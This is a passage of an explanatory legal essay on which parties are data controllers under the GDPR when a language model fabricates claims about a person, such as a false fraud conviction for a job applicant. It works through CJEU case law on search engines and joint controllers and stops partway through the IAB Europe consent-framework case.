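# Who is the data controller when an AI model makes claims about people

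## What a controller is, and how a model comes to say something false about a person

In EU and UK data protection law, the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Most legal duties fall on the controller. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person, called the data subject, who may never have dealt with the controller. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018 and which the UK kept in amended form when it left.

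The controller is easy to identify when a shop keeps a list of its customers. It is harder to identify with large language models, programs that generate text from statistical patterns in the text they trained on. These models sometimes generate a false factual statement about a real person, called a fabricated personal claim, and several companies may have contributed to it. A developer trained the model and decided how to release it. Another business, called an API deployer, may have built a product that uses the model through a programming interface (API). A retrieval provider, often a search engine, may have found the documents the model used for its answer.

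In an invented case, a recruitment agency gives its staff an assistant that reads applications and searches the web. The agency built it on another company's model and buys the search results from a third company. Ana Berg applies for a bookkeeping job. A recruiter asks the assistant to summarise her background and flag any concerns, and the answer falsely states that she has a conviction for fraud. She has never used the assistant, and she may never learn why the agency did not call her back. Four parties could be the controller of that statement: the model's developer, the agency, the search supplier and the user, here the recruiter who typed the question.

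### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection regulator reprints in CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, defines the key terms. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, and a name is the first identifier the Article lists. Processing means any operation on such data, including retrieval, use and dissemination. Generating a sentence about Ana Berg and showing it to a recruiter clearly counts as processing. The controller is the party that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

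A payroll bureau is a typical processor. It pays the people its client tells it to pay and has no use of its own for their bank details. Under Article 28, the controller may hire only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, the two must have a binding contract, and the processor may act only on documented instructions. The processor must also help the controller answer requests from data subjects, but it has no direct duty to those people to keep their data accurate or to correct it. If the developer is only the agency's processor, Ana Berg has to take her complaint to the agency, even though the agency cannot retrain the model.

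Under Article 26, parties that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They must agree which of them handles which duty and make the essence of the agreement available to data subjects. Ana Berg may exercise her rights against each of them, whatever they agree.

Companies usually write these labels into their contracts. The EU's national regulators, who meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), set out their common position in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). In their view, the roles depend on what each party actually does, so contract terms can help to identify the controller but are not decisive. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing for itself counts as a controller for that processing. Suppose the developer's terms call it a processor, but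 it keeps the agency's conversations to train its next model for its own ends. The developer is then a controller for that training, even if it is a processor for other operations.

A controller must decide both why and how personal data is processed, though it may leave some decisions about the means to others. JD Supra's *European Guidance On Data Controller And Processor Relationship Has Takeaways For GDPR*, a summary of the guidelines, lists the essential means that normally belong to the controller: the types of data, how long to keep them, whose data to collect and who gets access. A processor may choose hardware, software and technical security measures. Language models are hard to fit into this division because choosing a model resembles choosing software, but the model's training strongly affects what the assistant will generate about applicants.

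The EDPB also considers that a controller need not have access to the data. The developer could therefore still be a controller even if its staff never read the agency's conversations.

To find joint control, the regulators look for a common decision, or for converging decisions that complement each other and have a tangible effect on purposes and means. An important criterion is whether the processing would be impossible without both parties. The developer and the agency look like joint controllers on that criterion alone, because the sentence about Ana Berg required both the developer's model and the agency's question. But their joint participation must also extend to the purposes. The developer wants to sell access to a general-purpose model and the agency wants to screen applicants, so it is not obvious that they determined a purpose together.

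The recruiter is the weakest of the four candidates. According to the EDPB, the controller in practice is usually the organisation rather than an individual within it, so the recruiter's question normally counts as the agency's. A private person who asks a chatbot about a neighbour is in a different position, because Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activity. That exemption does not extend to a company that provides the chatbot.

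### What the controller owes the person described

The duties that bear on a false statement come from several parts of the GDPR:

- Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing. A recruitment agency would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the applicant's. Article 10 is stricter about criminal convictions: outside the control of official authority, a company may process such data only where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards.
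- Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires the controller to keep data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose at hand.
- Article 15 gives the data subject access to the data, along with any available information about their source if they did not come from her.
- Article 16 gives her a right to correction. While the controller checks a disputed fact, Article 18 lets her demand that it restrict its use of the data.
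- Article 17 gives her a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example where the processing was unlawful, subject to exceptions that include freedom of expression and information.

The controller must also be able to show that it complies with the principles in Article 5. For Ana Berg, these rights apply to both the sentence in her file and the model's tendency to produce it. The agency can delete the sentence in a minute, but an order to correct the file does not stop the model from producing it again.

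### Whether a false statement is personal data

The wording of the GDPR suggests that false information about a person can still be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be useless if only true information counted as personal data. A developer would therefore have little support for arguing that the rules don't apply to a claim about Ana Berg's conviction because the conviction never happened. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of an EU-hosted training text, explains that the accuracy requirement applies once something has qualified as personal data. *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that model output containing real people's names and biographical details is personal data, whether or not the details are correct.

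*Nowak*, a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), is the leading authority on how broad the definition of personal data is. The CJEU's reading of the GDPR binds national courts. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The examining body refused, saying the script contained no personal data. The CJEU disagreed, holding that "any information" in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR covered opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, if they related to the person by their content, purpose or effect. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were therefore both personal data.

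*Nowak* supports the conclusion about fabricated claims but does not quite decide it, because the case did not involve an invented fact. The court's remarks on accuracy come closer to deciding it. The judges reasoned that a wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the purpose of the script is to record what the candidate knew at the time. But if someone mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to Nowak, the data about him would be inaccurate. A model makes the same kind of error when it attributes to one Ana Berg a fraud conviction that belongs to another.

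The reasoning about wrong answers could also help a developer. If accuracy depends on purpose, and the purpose of a language model is to produce plausible text, then perhaps a false sentence is an accurate record of what the model produced. That argument might work for a researcher who stores outputs to study errors. It is much weaker for a recruitment assistant, because the agency deployed it to supply facts about applicants and the recruiter will read its answers as facts.

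*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), by the lawyer Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, argues that a generated statement about an identifiable person is not automatically personal data, and that whether it counts depends on whether the text appears fictional or factual. The paper discusses a complaint about ChatGPT output that falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children, alongside details that resembled his real life.

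The distinction has some merit. If a user asks for a crime story with a villain called Ana Berg, a reader of the story learns nothing about any applicant and would not think they had. But deciding by appearance has a drawback, because people copy text out of the conversation that made it look like fiction, and readers elsewhere may take it for a report. Article 4 also contains no exception for fiction, so the argument has to rest on whether a story "relates to" the real person at all. This question does not affect the agency's assistant, because its answer appears in a summary of a real applicant's background, next to facts from her own CV.

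Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain personal data. A displayed answer about a named applicant can be personal data either way.

### Personal data for whom

The same information can identify a person to one company and not to another. The CJEU addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their data.

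The court held that such coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the recipient has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the commenters, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the judges assessed the duty to inform from the position of the SRB, which had collected the comments and knew who wrote them. Deloitte's inability to identify the commenters did not remove that duty. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

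This relative approach changes nothing for the agency, which holds Ana Berg's CV. It also offers the developer little help when the model generates the answer, if the agency has sent her name and employment history in the prompt. Ruschemeier observes that a reader can often identify people from the context of a prompt or an output, or by using a search engine. The search supplier has a better argument because it may receive only the words "Ana Berg fraud", which could refer to any number of people, although the pages it returns may well identify one of them.

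The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would have written a relative test for personal data into Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if it might pass the information to someone who could. In its *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus*, the European Law Institute, an association of jurists, treats the change as codifying *EDPS v SRB*. It also calls for legal certainty about AI output and its relationship with the underlying model.

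Data protection regulators thought the amendment went well beyond codification. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then speaking as EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Governments largely sided with the regulators. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, removed the new definition in a draft of 20 February 2026. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled in March, Austria welcomed the removal, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated definition.

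The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and the final negotiations cannot begin until it does. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading its work, opposes any change to the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a dispute inside the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. The 2018 definition therefore still applies, as interpreted by the CJEU, and its replacement now looks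 unlikely.

An EU amendment to the GDPR would not apply in the UK, which has its own version of the regulation. UK courts may consider CJEU rulings made after 2020 but need not follow them, so *EDPS v SRB* is only persuasive authority there.

### Three routes to a fabricated claim

The model may have filled a gap from its weights. A language model calculates, word by word, which continuation of the text is probable, rather than looking up a record of Ana Berg, so it can write fluently about her even if its training text never mentioned her. A request to flag concerns makes words about misconduct more probable, and a model whose training rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance will tend to guess. Meyerdierks and Jansen stress that such output is new information, not an error reproduced from the training data, and they regard the capacity to produce it as inherent in probabilistic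 models. The training text may also have contained another person with her name. Ruschemeier points out that the people in the training data need not be the people whom the output describes, even when the names match. The CV in the prompt ties the sentence to this applicant.

A second possibility is that the model mixes up retrieved documents. The assistant sends a query to the search supplier and receives extracts from several pages. One might be from a court report about a different Ana Berg in another city. Or it might be from a report on a fraud trial that names the right Ana Berg because she gave evidence as the company's bookkeeper, but the extract ends before that detail. The model then combines the extracts with the CV into a single biography. Every page may be true, and the falsehood arises when the model combines them. This makes it hard to blame the publishers, and the supplier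 can correctly say that it delivered accurate documents.

Finally, the model may repeat a falsehood that someone gave it. For example, a former colleague accuses Ana Berg of fraud in a blog post, the search supplier returns the post, and the model restates the accusation as a finding. The recruiter may also introduce the error by asking how serious her fraud conviction was, when there had been only a rumour. In both cases the falsehood originates with a person outside the assistant, and the blogger may be separately liable for publishing it. The assistant still contributes to the error if it drops context that would have made a reader doubt the accusation.

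Each step on these routes has someone who can change it:

| Step | Who controls it | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The training data, and how far training rewards the model for declining to answer |
| Release of the model | Developer | Output filters, default settings, conditions of use |
| Design of the assistant | Agency | The choice of model, its standing instructions, whether it may search the web, which details go into a query |
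| Search | Search supplier | Which pages are in the index, their ranking, the length of the extracts |
| The question | Recruiter, under the agency's rules | The wording and any attached documents |
| Use of the answer | Agency | Whether anyone checks the claim before it affects the application |

Practical control of this kind is evidence of who the controller is, but having it is not the same as being the controller. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* describes how the supplier of a model has the expertise to modify it but usually does not know the circumstances in which a customer will use it, while the customer knows the circumstances but usually cannot alter the model. Here, only the agency knows that the assistant's answers decide who gets an interview, and only the developer can change how the model behaves when it lacks information. The same text regards the developer as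 the likely controller for personal data in training. Whether the developer is also responsible for an answer the model generates two years later in another company's product is a separate question.

The division changes if the agency downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. It could then adjust the weights itself, if it had the expertise. If it can reach the model only over an API, its tools are cruder. It can test the assistant on known cases before release, filter inputs, check outputs, or switch off web search. Switching off search would prevent mix-ups between retrieved pages, but it might also lead the model to fill more gaps from its weights.

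Ana Berg cannot tell from the sentence which route produced it. She would need to see the prompt, the query and the extracts that the search returned, and those records, if anyone kept them, are held by the companies whose responsibility is in dispute. She could obtain some of the records through her right of access under Article 15, but she must first know which company to ask.

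## Search engines: Google Spain and the rulings that followed

A search engine copies and indexes pages that other people wrote and returns links to them. The CJEU's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) established that the search engine's operator is a controller even if it doesn't know whom the pages describe. The court decided the case under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's definition of a controller almost word for word.

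### The auction notices

In January and March 1998, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices of a property auction held to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. It later put the pages online. More than ten years after the notices first appeared, a Google search for his name still returned links to those pages, although the debt proceedings had ended long before.

He asked the newspaper to remove his details in 2009, and it refused because the Ministry of Labour had ordered the publication. In 2010 he complained to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, about both the newspaper and Google. Nobody disputed that the notices were true, and the AEPD rejected the complaint against the newspaper because they were lawful and meant to attract bidders. But it ordered Google to withdraw the data from its index. Google challenged the order, and Spain's National High Court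 asked the CJEU whether a search engine operator was a controller.

Google argued that its search engine handled everything on the web without distinguishing personal data from other material, and that it neither knew of the data about Costeja González nor controlled them. It said that anyone who wanted information removed should therefore go to the publisher, who had made it public, could judge whether publication was lawful, and could take the page down.

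These arguments largely convinced the Advocate General, a member of the court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. Jääskinen (2013), in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, reasoned that controllers must be aware of what kind of personal data they are processing and why, whereas a search engine operator knows only that web pages are statistically likely to contain some. The operator also cannot change anything on the publisher's server, and a search engine in its basic form creates no "new autonomous content" but only shows where existing content can be found. He added that, on a literal reading of the directive, a law professor who downloads court judgments to a laptop would be a controller too. He would have treated the operator as a controller only in narrow circumstances, for example if it ignored code that a publisher had added to keep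 a page out of search indexes.

His most forceful argument concerned sensitive data. The law prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion and political opinions unless an exception applies. Some web pages inevitably contain such data. Jääskinen warned that if the operator were the controller of the data on those pages, its activity would automatically be illegal, which he considered absurd.

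### Why the court held Google responsible

The judges disagreed with him. They treated Google's processing as separate from the newspaper's. *La Vanguardia* had put the notices on a web page. Google had collected them, indexed them and displayed links to them in search results, and it had decided why and how to do this. Google was therefore the controller of its own search activity, even though it had no control over the newspaper's page and had not altered the notices or singled them out from other material.

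The CJEU also relied on the purpose of the definition, which is broad so that people receive "effective and complete protection". Publishers alone cannot provide that protection, because other websites can easily copy a page, some publishers are outside the reach of EU law, and a publisher may be able to rely on a journalism exemption that does not appear to cover search engines. The court also held that Google was responsible even though publishers can use exclusion codes, and would remain so even if that option made the publishers joint controllers.

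Much of the court's reasoning concerned searches for a person's name. Without a search engine, someone would have had to know where to look in the newspaper's archive to find the auction notices. A name search gives any user a "structured overview" of what the web contains about a person, from which the user can build a more or less detailed profile. Connecting much of that information without a search engine would have been impossible or very difficult. The court therefore considered that a link in the search results could interfere with someone's privacy more than the original page did.

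Google therefore had to be ready to remove links from the results for a person's name (delisting), even if the page was lawful and stayed online. Even true information can be delisted if it has become irrelevant or excessive over time. The person's rights usually outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but not always, particularly if the person plays a role in public life.

The judges added that a search engine operator must meet the requirements of data protection law only "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". They did not explain the phrase, and it does not appear in the definition of a controller. It allowed them to hold that Google was a controller without deciding that it had all the duties of a publisher.

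### Sensitive data, but only on request

In *GC and Others*, decided in September 2019, the CJEU used that limit to deal with the problem Jääskinen had foreseen. Four people in France had asked Google to delist pages about them. A local politician objected to a satirical video montage that linked her romantically to the mayor she had worked for. A former spokesman for the Church of Scientology objected to an article that named him in its account of a suicide. Another man objected to reports of a criminal investigation that had ended in his discharge, and a fourth person to court reports of his conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused all four requests, and the French data protection authority closed the complaints that followed. The four then went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

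The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data, and the restrictions on data about crime, apply to every controller, including a search engine operator. But the operator is responsible for displaying a link in the results for someone's name, not for a third party's publication of the data. Given its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, it therefore has to check a link only after the person asks. In 2025, by contrast, the same court required an online marketplace to check adverts for sensitive data before publishing them. After a request, Google must in principle remove a link to sensitive data, and may keep it only if that is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

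This kept search engines lawful, but they process sensitive data before any request arrives, and the court thought it scarcely conceivable that an operator would first ask everyone concerned for consent. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) observes that nobody has ever established which exception Google had been using. A developer that wants the same treatment for a language model would therefore have no general GDPR exemption to cite and would be asking for a concession that the judges based on how search engines work.

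The judgment also treats information about criminal proceedings as data about offences, whether or not the criminal court finds that the person committed one. By the same logic, a false statement that Ana Berg has a conviction for fraud probably falls under the restrictions in Article 10. Where Google may keep its links to old reports of a prosecution, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, at the latest when the person complains. A report of an acquittal, for instance, has to come first. The judges expected Google to take some responsibility for the impression the list creates as a whole, even if every page on it was accurate when written.

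### What counts as enough evidence

The CJEU's *TU, RE v Google LLC* (2022) is closer to Ana Berg's situation than Costeja González's case, because the claimants said the linked articles were false, while Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking to something true. TU headed several investment companies, and RE was his partner. In 2015 a website published three articles criticising the companies' investment model, one of them with photographs of TU in a luxury car and a helicopter. Other publications had accused the New York company that ran the website of publishing damaging reports and then offering to delete them for money. Google refused to delist the articles, partly because it did not know whether they were inaccurate.

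Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that it could be reasonable to require TU and RE to sue the publisher first and obtain at least a provisional ruling on whether the articles were true. The CJEU rejected this as an unreasonable burden and set out a different procedure. Under that procedure, if a significant part of the content is false, the privacy of the person it describes outweighs freedom of information, because the right to inform and to be informed does not include a right to spread false information. This applies only to statements of fact, since opinions cannot be proved true or false.

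The person making the request must show that the inaccuracy is manifest. They need only bring the evidence that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to find. What Google must do then depends on what it receives:

| What the person sends | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Evidence that a significant part of the content is obviously false | Remove the link from the results for that person's name |
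| A court decision against the publisher finding, at least provisionally, that a significant part is false | Remove the link |
| Evidence that leaves the matter in doubt | It may keep the link, and the person can go to a supervisory authority or a court |
| Evidence of an error that is minor in relation to the whole article | It need not remove the link because of that error |
| Notice that a case about the accuracy of the content is under way | Add a warning about the case to the search results |

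The operator does not have to look for facts missing from the request or hear the publisher's side. According to the CJEU, that would exceed the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The court also feared that an operator with a duty to investigate would delist pages almost automatically to avoid the work, making accurate articles hard for the public to find.

The test works best for people who can refute a claim with an official record. If a blog post said that Ana Berg had a conviction for fraud, an official certificate showing no criminal record could well be enough to have the post delisted. She would have much more difficulty if the post said only that a colleague had suspected her of fraud.

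The claimants also objected to thumbnails, the small copies of their photographs that appeared in Google's image search. The court was stricter about these. It held that Google carries out "autonomous processing" when it takes pictures out of articles and displays them separately, and that this is distinct from both the publisher's processing and Google's own linking to the page. A court must therefore assess the thumbnails by the information they give the public on their own, together with any text directly beside them, and disregard the context of the original article. Even if Google was entitled to keep the link to the article, it might have to remove the photographs.

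In the UK, *Google Spain* and *GC and Others* still bind the lower courts, while the later *TU and RE* is only persuasive.

### The Milan order

In October 2026 a court in Milan upheld a collective action by members of the Italian association Algopolio and ordered Google to change its procedure for removal requests by 15 November. D'Enrico (2026), in *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*, reports that Google must let users attach documents and must give understandable, case-specific reasons for any refusal. Google faces a penalty of 20,000 euros for each day of delay. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, citing the news agency ANSA, reports that the court found Google's reliance on standardised, automated replies did not satisfy Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR, which contain the rights to erasure and objection.

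Google said it would appeal. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that dedicated teams carefully examine every case. Barbara Randazzo, a lawyer for the claimants, told the same outlet that the court requires individual procedures instead of automated ones. The order is a first-instance decision and may be overturned on appeal. If it is upheld, duties that arise on request will become more expensive to meet, because a company will not be able to answer many complaints with the same few paragraphs. Articles 17 and 21 apply to all controllers, so an AI company that did the same could face the same objection.

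### How far the reasoning applies to language models

A chatbot's answer about a named person is closer to a profile than a list of links is, because the model combines the information into a finished biography, while a search engine leaves its users to open the pages and do that themselves. If the structured overview was a reason to hold Google responsible, it is a better reason to hold a company responsible for a chatbot that it offers to the public. The company would probably fail, as Google did, if it argued that its system handles personal data and other material alike, or that it took the data from pages already on the web.

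The comparison appeals to AI companies mainly because of the limit that came with it. In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz criticises the view, which he attributes to some privacy activists, that language models are illegal in the EU because nobody can yet guarantee that they won't produce false statements about people. He replies that the accuracy principle is not absolute. In his view, a false answer alone does not prove a breach, but a provider could breach the principle by failing to take proportionate steps within its powers and capabilities, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse questions about private individuals.

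Barczentewicz distinguishes two ways of thinking about these models. If they are mainly creative tools, perhaps readers should not judge their sentences as true or false, but it might then be reasonable to restrict their training data or require more prominent warnings. If they are tools for organising information, they should be given the flexibility that EU courts showed search engines. He prefers the second description because people already use models to look things up. However, that description makes it harder for developers to argue that a model's purpose is only to produce plausible text.

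*GC and Others* is the best legal support for flexibility, because it kept search engines lawful by making their duties depend on a request. A developer that trains a model on large parts of the web faces the problem Jääskinen foresaw for search engines. It cannot get consent from everyone whose health or religion the pages mention, and a ban that applied fully from the start might leave it no lawful way to train on them. Barczentewicz also compares today's models to the search engines of the late 1990s, when strict rules could have prevented benefits that people now take for granted. That comparison is less persuasive, because his argument depends on people already using models in place of search.

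The analogy with search engines is weakest on the point that matters most for Ana Berg, because a model writes the sentence itself, while a search engine can remove a link and leave the source standing. In 2014 the court rejected Google's defence that it only pointed to what others had written, and a company whose model invents a conviction cannot make that defence at all. Jääskinen would have considered an index accurate as long as the search term appeared on the linked page. When a model generates a claim from its weights, there is no linked page to check. If it answers from retrieved documents, a similar test would be whether they support the sentence, and a biography that mixes up two women called Ana Berg would fail it.

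The ruling on thumbnails also suggests stricter treatment of chatbots. Google had only copied and shrunk the photographs, yet the judges assessed the thumbnails separately from the article, partly because a user may want only the picture. Someone who asks a chatbot about a person may likewise read the answer without opening a source. Google now also places AI-written answers above its links, and disputes over them have led to rulings in Germany.

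The reasons for excusing Google from investigating do not carry over easily to AI models either. The court thought that a search engine operator could not reasonably establish whether someone else's article was true, and that requiring it to investigate might cause the public to lose access to true articles. If a model has made up the claim, there is no publisher to consult, and the public loses nothing when the claim is removed. It would also be odd to make Ana Berg prove a manifest error while the company did not check its own records of how the answer arose.

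Delisting is also a precise remedy, because it breaks the connection between one name and one page. A model has no separate entry for Ana Berg that the developer could delete. The developer could block all answers about her name, but that would suppress true statements too and affect everyone who shares the name. Changing the weights might work better, but it is harder, and the model could still produce the claim if the question were worded differently.

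Duties that begin with a request also depend on people knowing what to complain about. Costeja González could type his name into Google and see the links. Ana Berg has no access to the agency's assistant, and the same model might give her a different answer elsewhere. If the law treated the developer exactly like a search engine, the developer's duty to correct the claim might never begin.

The search supplier's position is much closer to Google's. It decides for its own purposes which pages to collect and how to index them, so under *Google Spain* it is probably the controller of its index. If a former colleague's blog post falsely accuses Ana Berg of fraud, delisting the post would keep it out of the assistant's sources. But the CJEU's reasoning concerned a list of links that any internet user could see by searching for a name. The supplier sends its results to a model inside another company's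 product, and the recruiter may see only the summary. None of the three judgments settles whether a right to delisting extends to results that only a model receives.

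## Fan pages, Like buttons and consent pop-ups: duties shared between companies

In *Google Spain*, the newspaper published the notices and Google indexed them, so the CJEU could hold each company responsible for its own activity. Responsibility is harder to divide when two companies take part in the same operation, such as when one designs a tool and the other installs it. The court decided four such cases between 2018 and 2024. *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) and *Fashion ID* (2019) arose under the 1995 directive and still bind the lower courts in the UK. UK courts may consider *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023) and *IAB Europe* (2024), which arose under the GDPR, but don't have to follow them.

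### A company's page on Facebook

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German training company, promoted its courses on a Facebook fan page, an account businesses can use to present themselves to Facebook members and other visitors. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), a press summary of the judgment, Facebook stored a cookie on the device of anyone who opened the page. The cookie contained a unique code, stayed active for two years, and could be matched with the connection data of registered Facebook users. Facebook used the data to produce visitor statistics, which the page's administrator could get for free, but only in anonymous form and on terms it could not negotiate.

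In November 2011 the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate its page, because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that it had not commissioned Facebook to process any data that the company controlled or could influence, so the authority should have acted against Facebook.

Nobody disputed that Facebook was a controller, and the court accepted that Facebook primarily determined the purposes and means of the processing. But it held that the administrator was a joint controller. The administrator could ask for figures on its visitors' age, sex, occupation, interests, purchases and location, and in doing so it requested the processing of the underlying data. This benefited the administrator, because the figures helped it decide where to make special offers or hold events.

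Data protection law still applied to the company, even though it used a platform designed by someone else and never saw the raw data. The judges did not make every Facebook user a controller, but the company had done more than use the network. By creating a page, it gave Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on visitors' devices, including those of people with no Facebook account. The court thought the company's responsibility towards people without an account was even greater, because simply visiting the page started the processing of their data.

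### A Like button in an online shop

Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, embedded Facebook's Like button in its website. Code on its page made each visitor's browser fetch the button from Facebook and, in the process, send Facebook the visitor's IP address and other technical data. According to the CJEU's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), this seems to have happened without the visitor's knowledge, whether or not the visitor clicked the button or was a Facebook member. A consumer association sued the shop for sending the data without informing visitors or getting their consent.

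Fashion ID had even less say over the data than Wirtschaftsakademie. It decided only to install the button; it could not choose which data the browser sent, and it received no statistics. The court still held that the shop could be a joint controller of the collection of the data and their transmission to Facebook. *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, a case note by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, attributes this to the findings that the shop knew what the button did and that it exercised "decisive influence", because the transmission could not have happened without the button.

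The shop also had its own purpose, which was to make its goods more visible on Facebook when a visitor clicked the button. The court regarded the data, which Facebook could use commercially, as what Facebook received in return for this publicity. Collecting and transmitting the data therefore served the economic interests of both companies, even though they wanted different things from it.

The judges then set a limit that *Wirtschaftsakademie* had not. Once Facebook had the data, it alone decided what to do with them. It seemed impossible that Fashion ID determined the purposes and means of that later processing, so the shop was not a controller of it. The lawyers Gerlach, Mantovani and Reggiani (2019) still considered the court's view of joint control broad.

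Fashion ID's duties covered the same two operations, collection and transmission. When it collected visitors' data, it had to tell them who it was and why it was collecting the data. If the processing depended on consent, Fashion ID had to obtain consent for those two operations only. The court gave this task to Fashion ID because a visit to its website triggered the transmission, so a request from Facebook would have come too late. If the companies relied on legitimate interests instead, each needed its own.

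### A health app that nobody bought

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* concerned a Lithuanian app from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the health minister told the National Public Health Centre to arrange the immediate purchase of a system for monitoring people exposed to the virus. A person who claimed to represent the centre then told a company, ITSS, that the centre had chosen it to build an app. Employees of the centre emailed ITSS about the questions to include in the app.

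The app appeared in Google's store on 4 April and in Apple's two days later. Before it closed on 26 May, 3,802 people had entered data such as their names, addresses, personal identification numbers and coordinates. Its privacy policy named both the centre and ITSS as controllers. But the centre never signed a contract, acquired the app or authorised its release. In mid-May it asked ITSS to remove its name, and in June it ended the purchase for lack of money.

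The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre 12,000 euros and ITSS 3,000 euros as joint controllers. In court, each argued that the other was the only controller. ITSS said it had acted only as a processor, following the centre's instructions.

The CJEU asked whether the centre had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends. It took this test from a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who noted down details of people they visited door to door. The religious community was a joint controller with those members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. *Protection of personal data* (2024), the CJEU's digest of its rulings, records that the community could be a joint controller without having access to the notes or giving its members written instructions.

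The health centre met the test in principle because it had commissioned the app to manage the pandemic, intended it to process users' data, and helped to decide the app's questions. It met the test even if it had handled no data itself, and even though there was no contract and the app went public without its permission. But the centre would not be a controller if it had expressly objected before the app became available, because ITSS could not then have been processing the resulting data on its behalf. The Lithuanian court had to establish whether it had objected in time.

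The judges gave little weight to the privacy policy. A document naming an organisation as controller counts only if the organisation agreed to it, expressly or implicitly. This protects a company when a partner names it as controller without its agreement.

ITSS's role was less clear. The Lithuanian court had noted that ITSS was not expected to pursue any aim except payment for the app, which fits a processor better than a controller. The CJEU explained when two parties are joint controllers but left the Lithuanian court to apply that to ITSS. A controller can also be fined for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor pursues its own purposes or departs from the controller's arrangements. A fine for the controller's own conduct or for its processor's requires intent or negligence.

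Some of the app's testing had used fictitious entries, and the court also held that data about a person who does not exist are not personal data. A developer could not use this remark to defend a fabricated conviction for Ana Berg, because she exists.

### A standard for consent pop-ups

IAB Europe is an association of digital advertising companies. It designed the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a set of rules behind many of the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. The framework combines technical specifications with contractual obligations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it is meant to let websites, data brokers and advertising platforms process visitors' data lawfully.

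When a visitor makes a choice in the pop-up, software on the website encodes it in a series of characters called the TC String. The website passes the string to companies that take part in real-time bidding, an automated auction in which advertisers compete to show that visitor an advert. Each company can read from the string whether the visitor has consented to that company using the visitor's data. IAB Europe wrote the rules for creating, storing and sharing the string, but the websites and advertising companies operated the system.

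The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had complained about the framework, reports in *European Court of Justice finds IAB Europe responsible for “TCF” consent spam* that IAB Europe argued that it was not a controller because it only set the rules. Belgium's data protection authority rejected that defence in February 2022 and fined the association 250,000 euros. The association appealed to the Market Court, a division of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred two questions to the CJEU.

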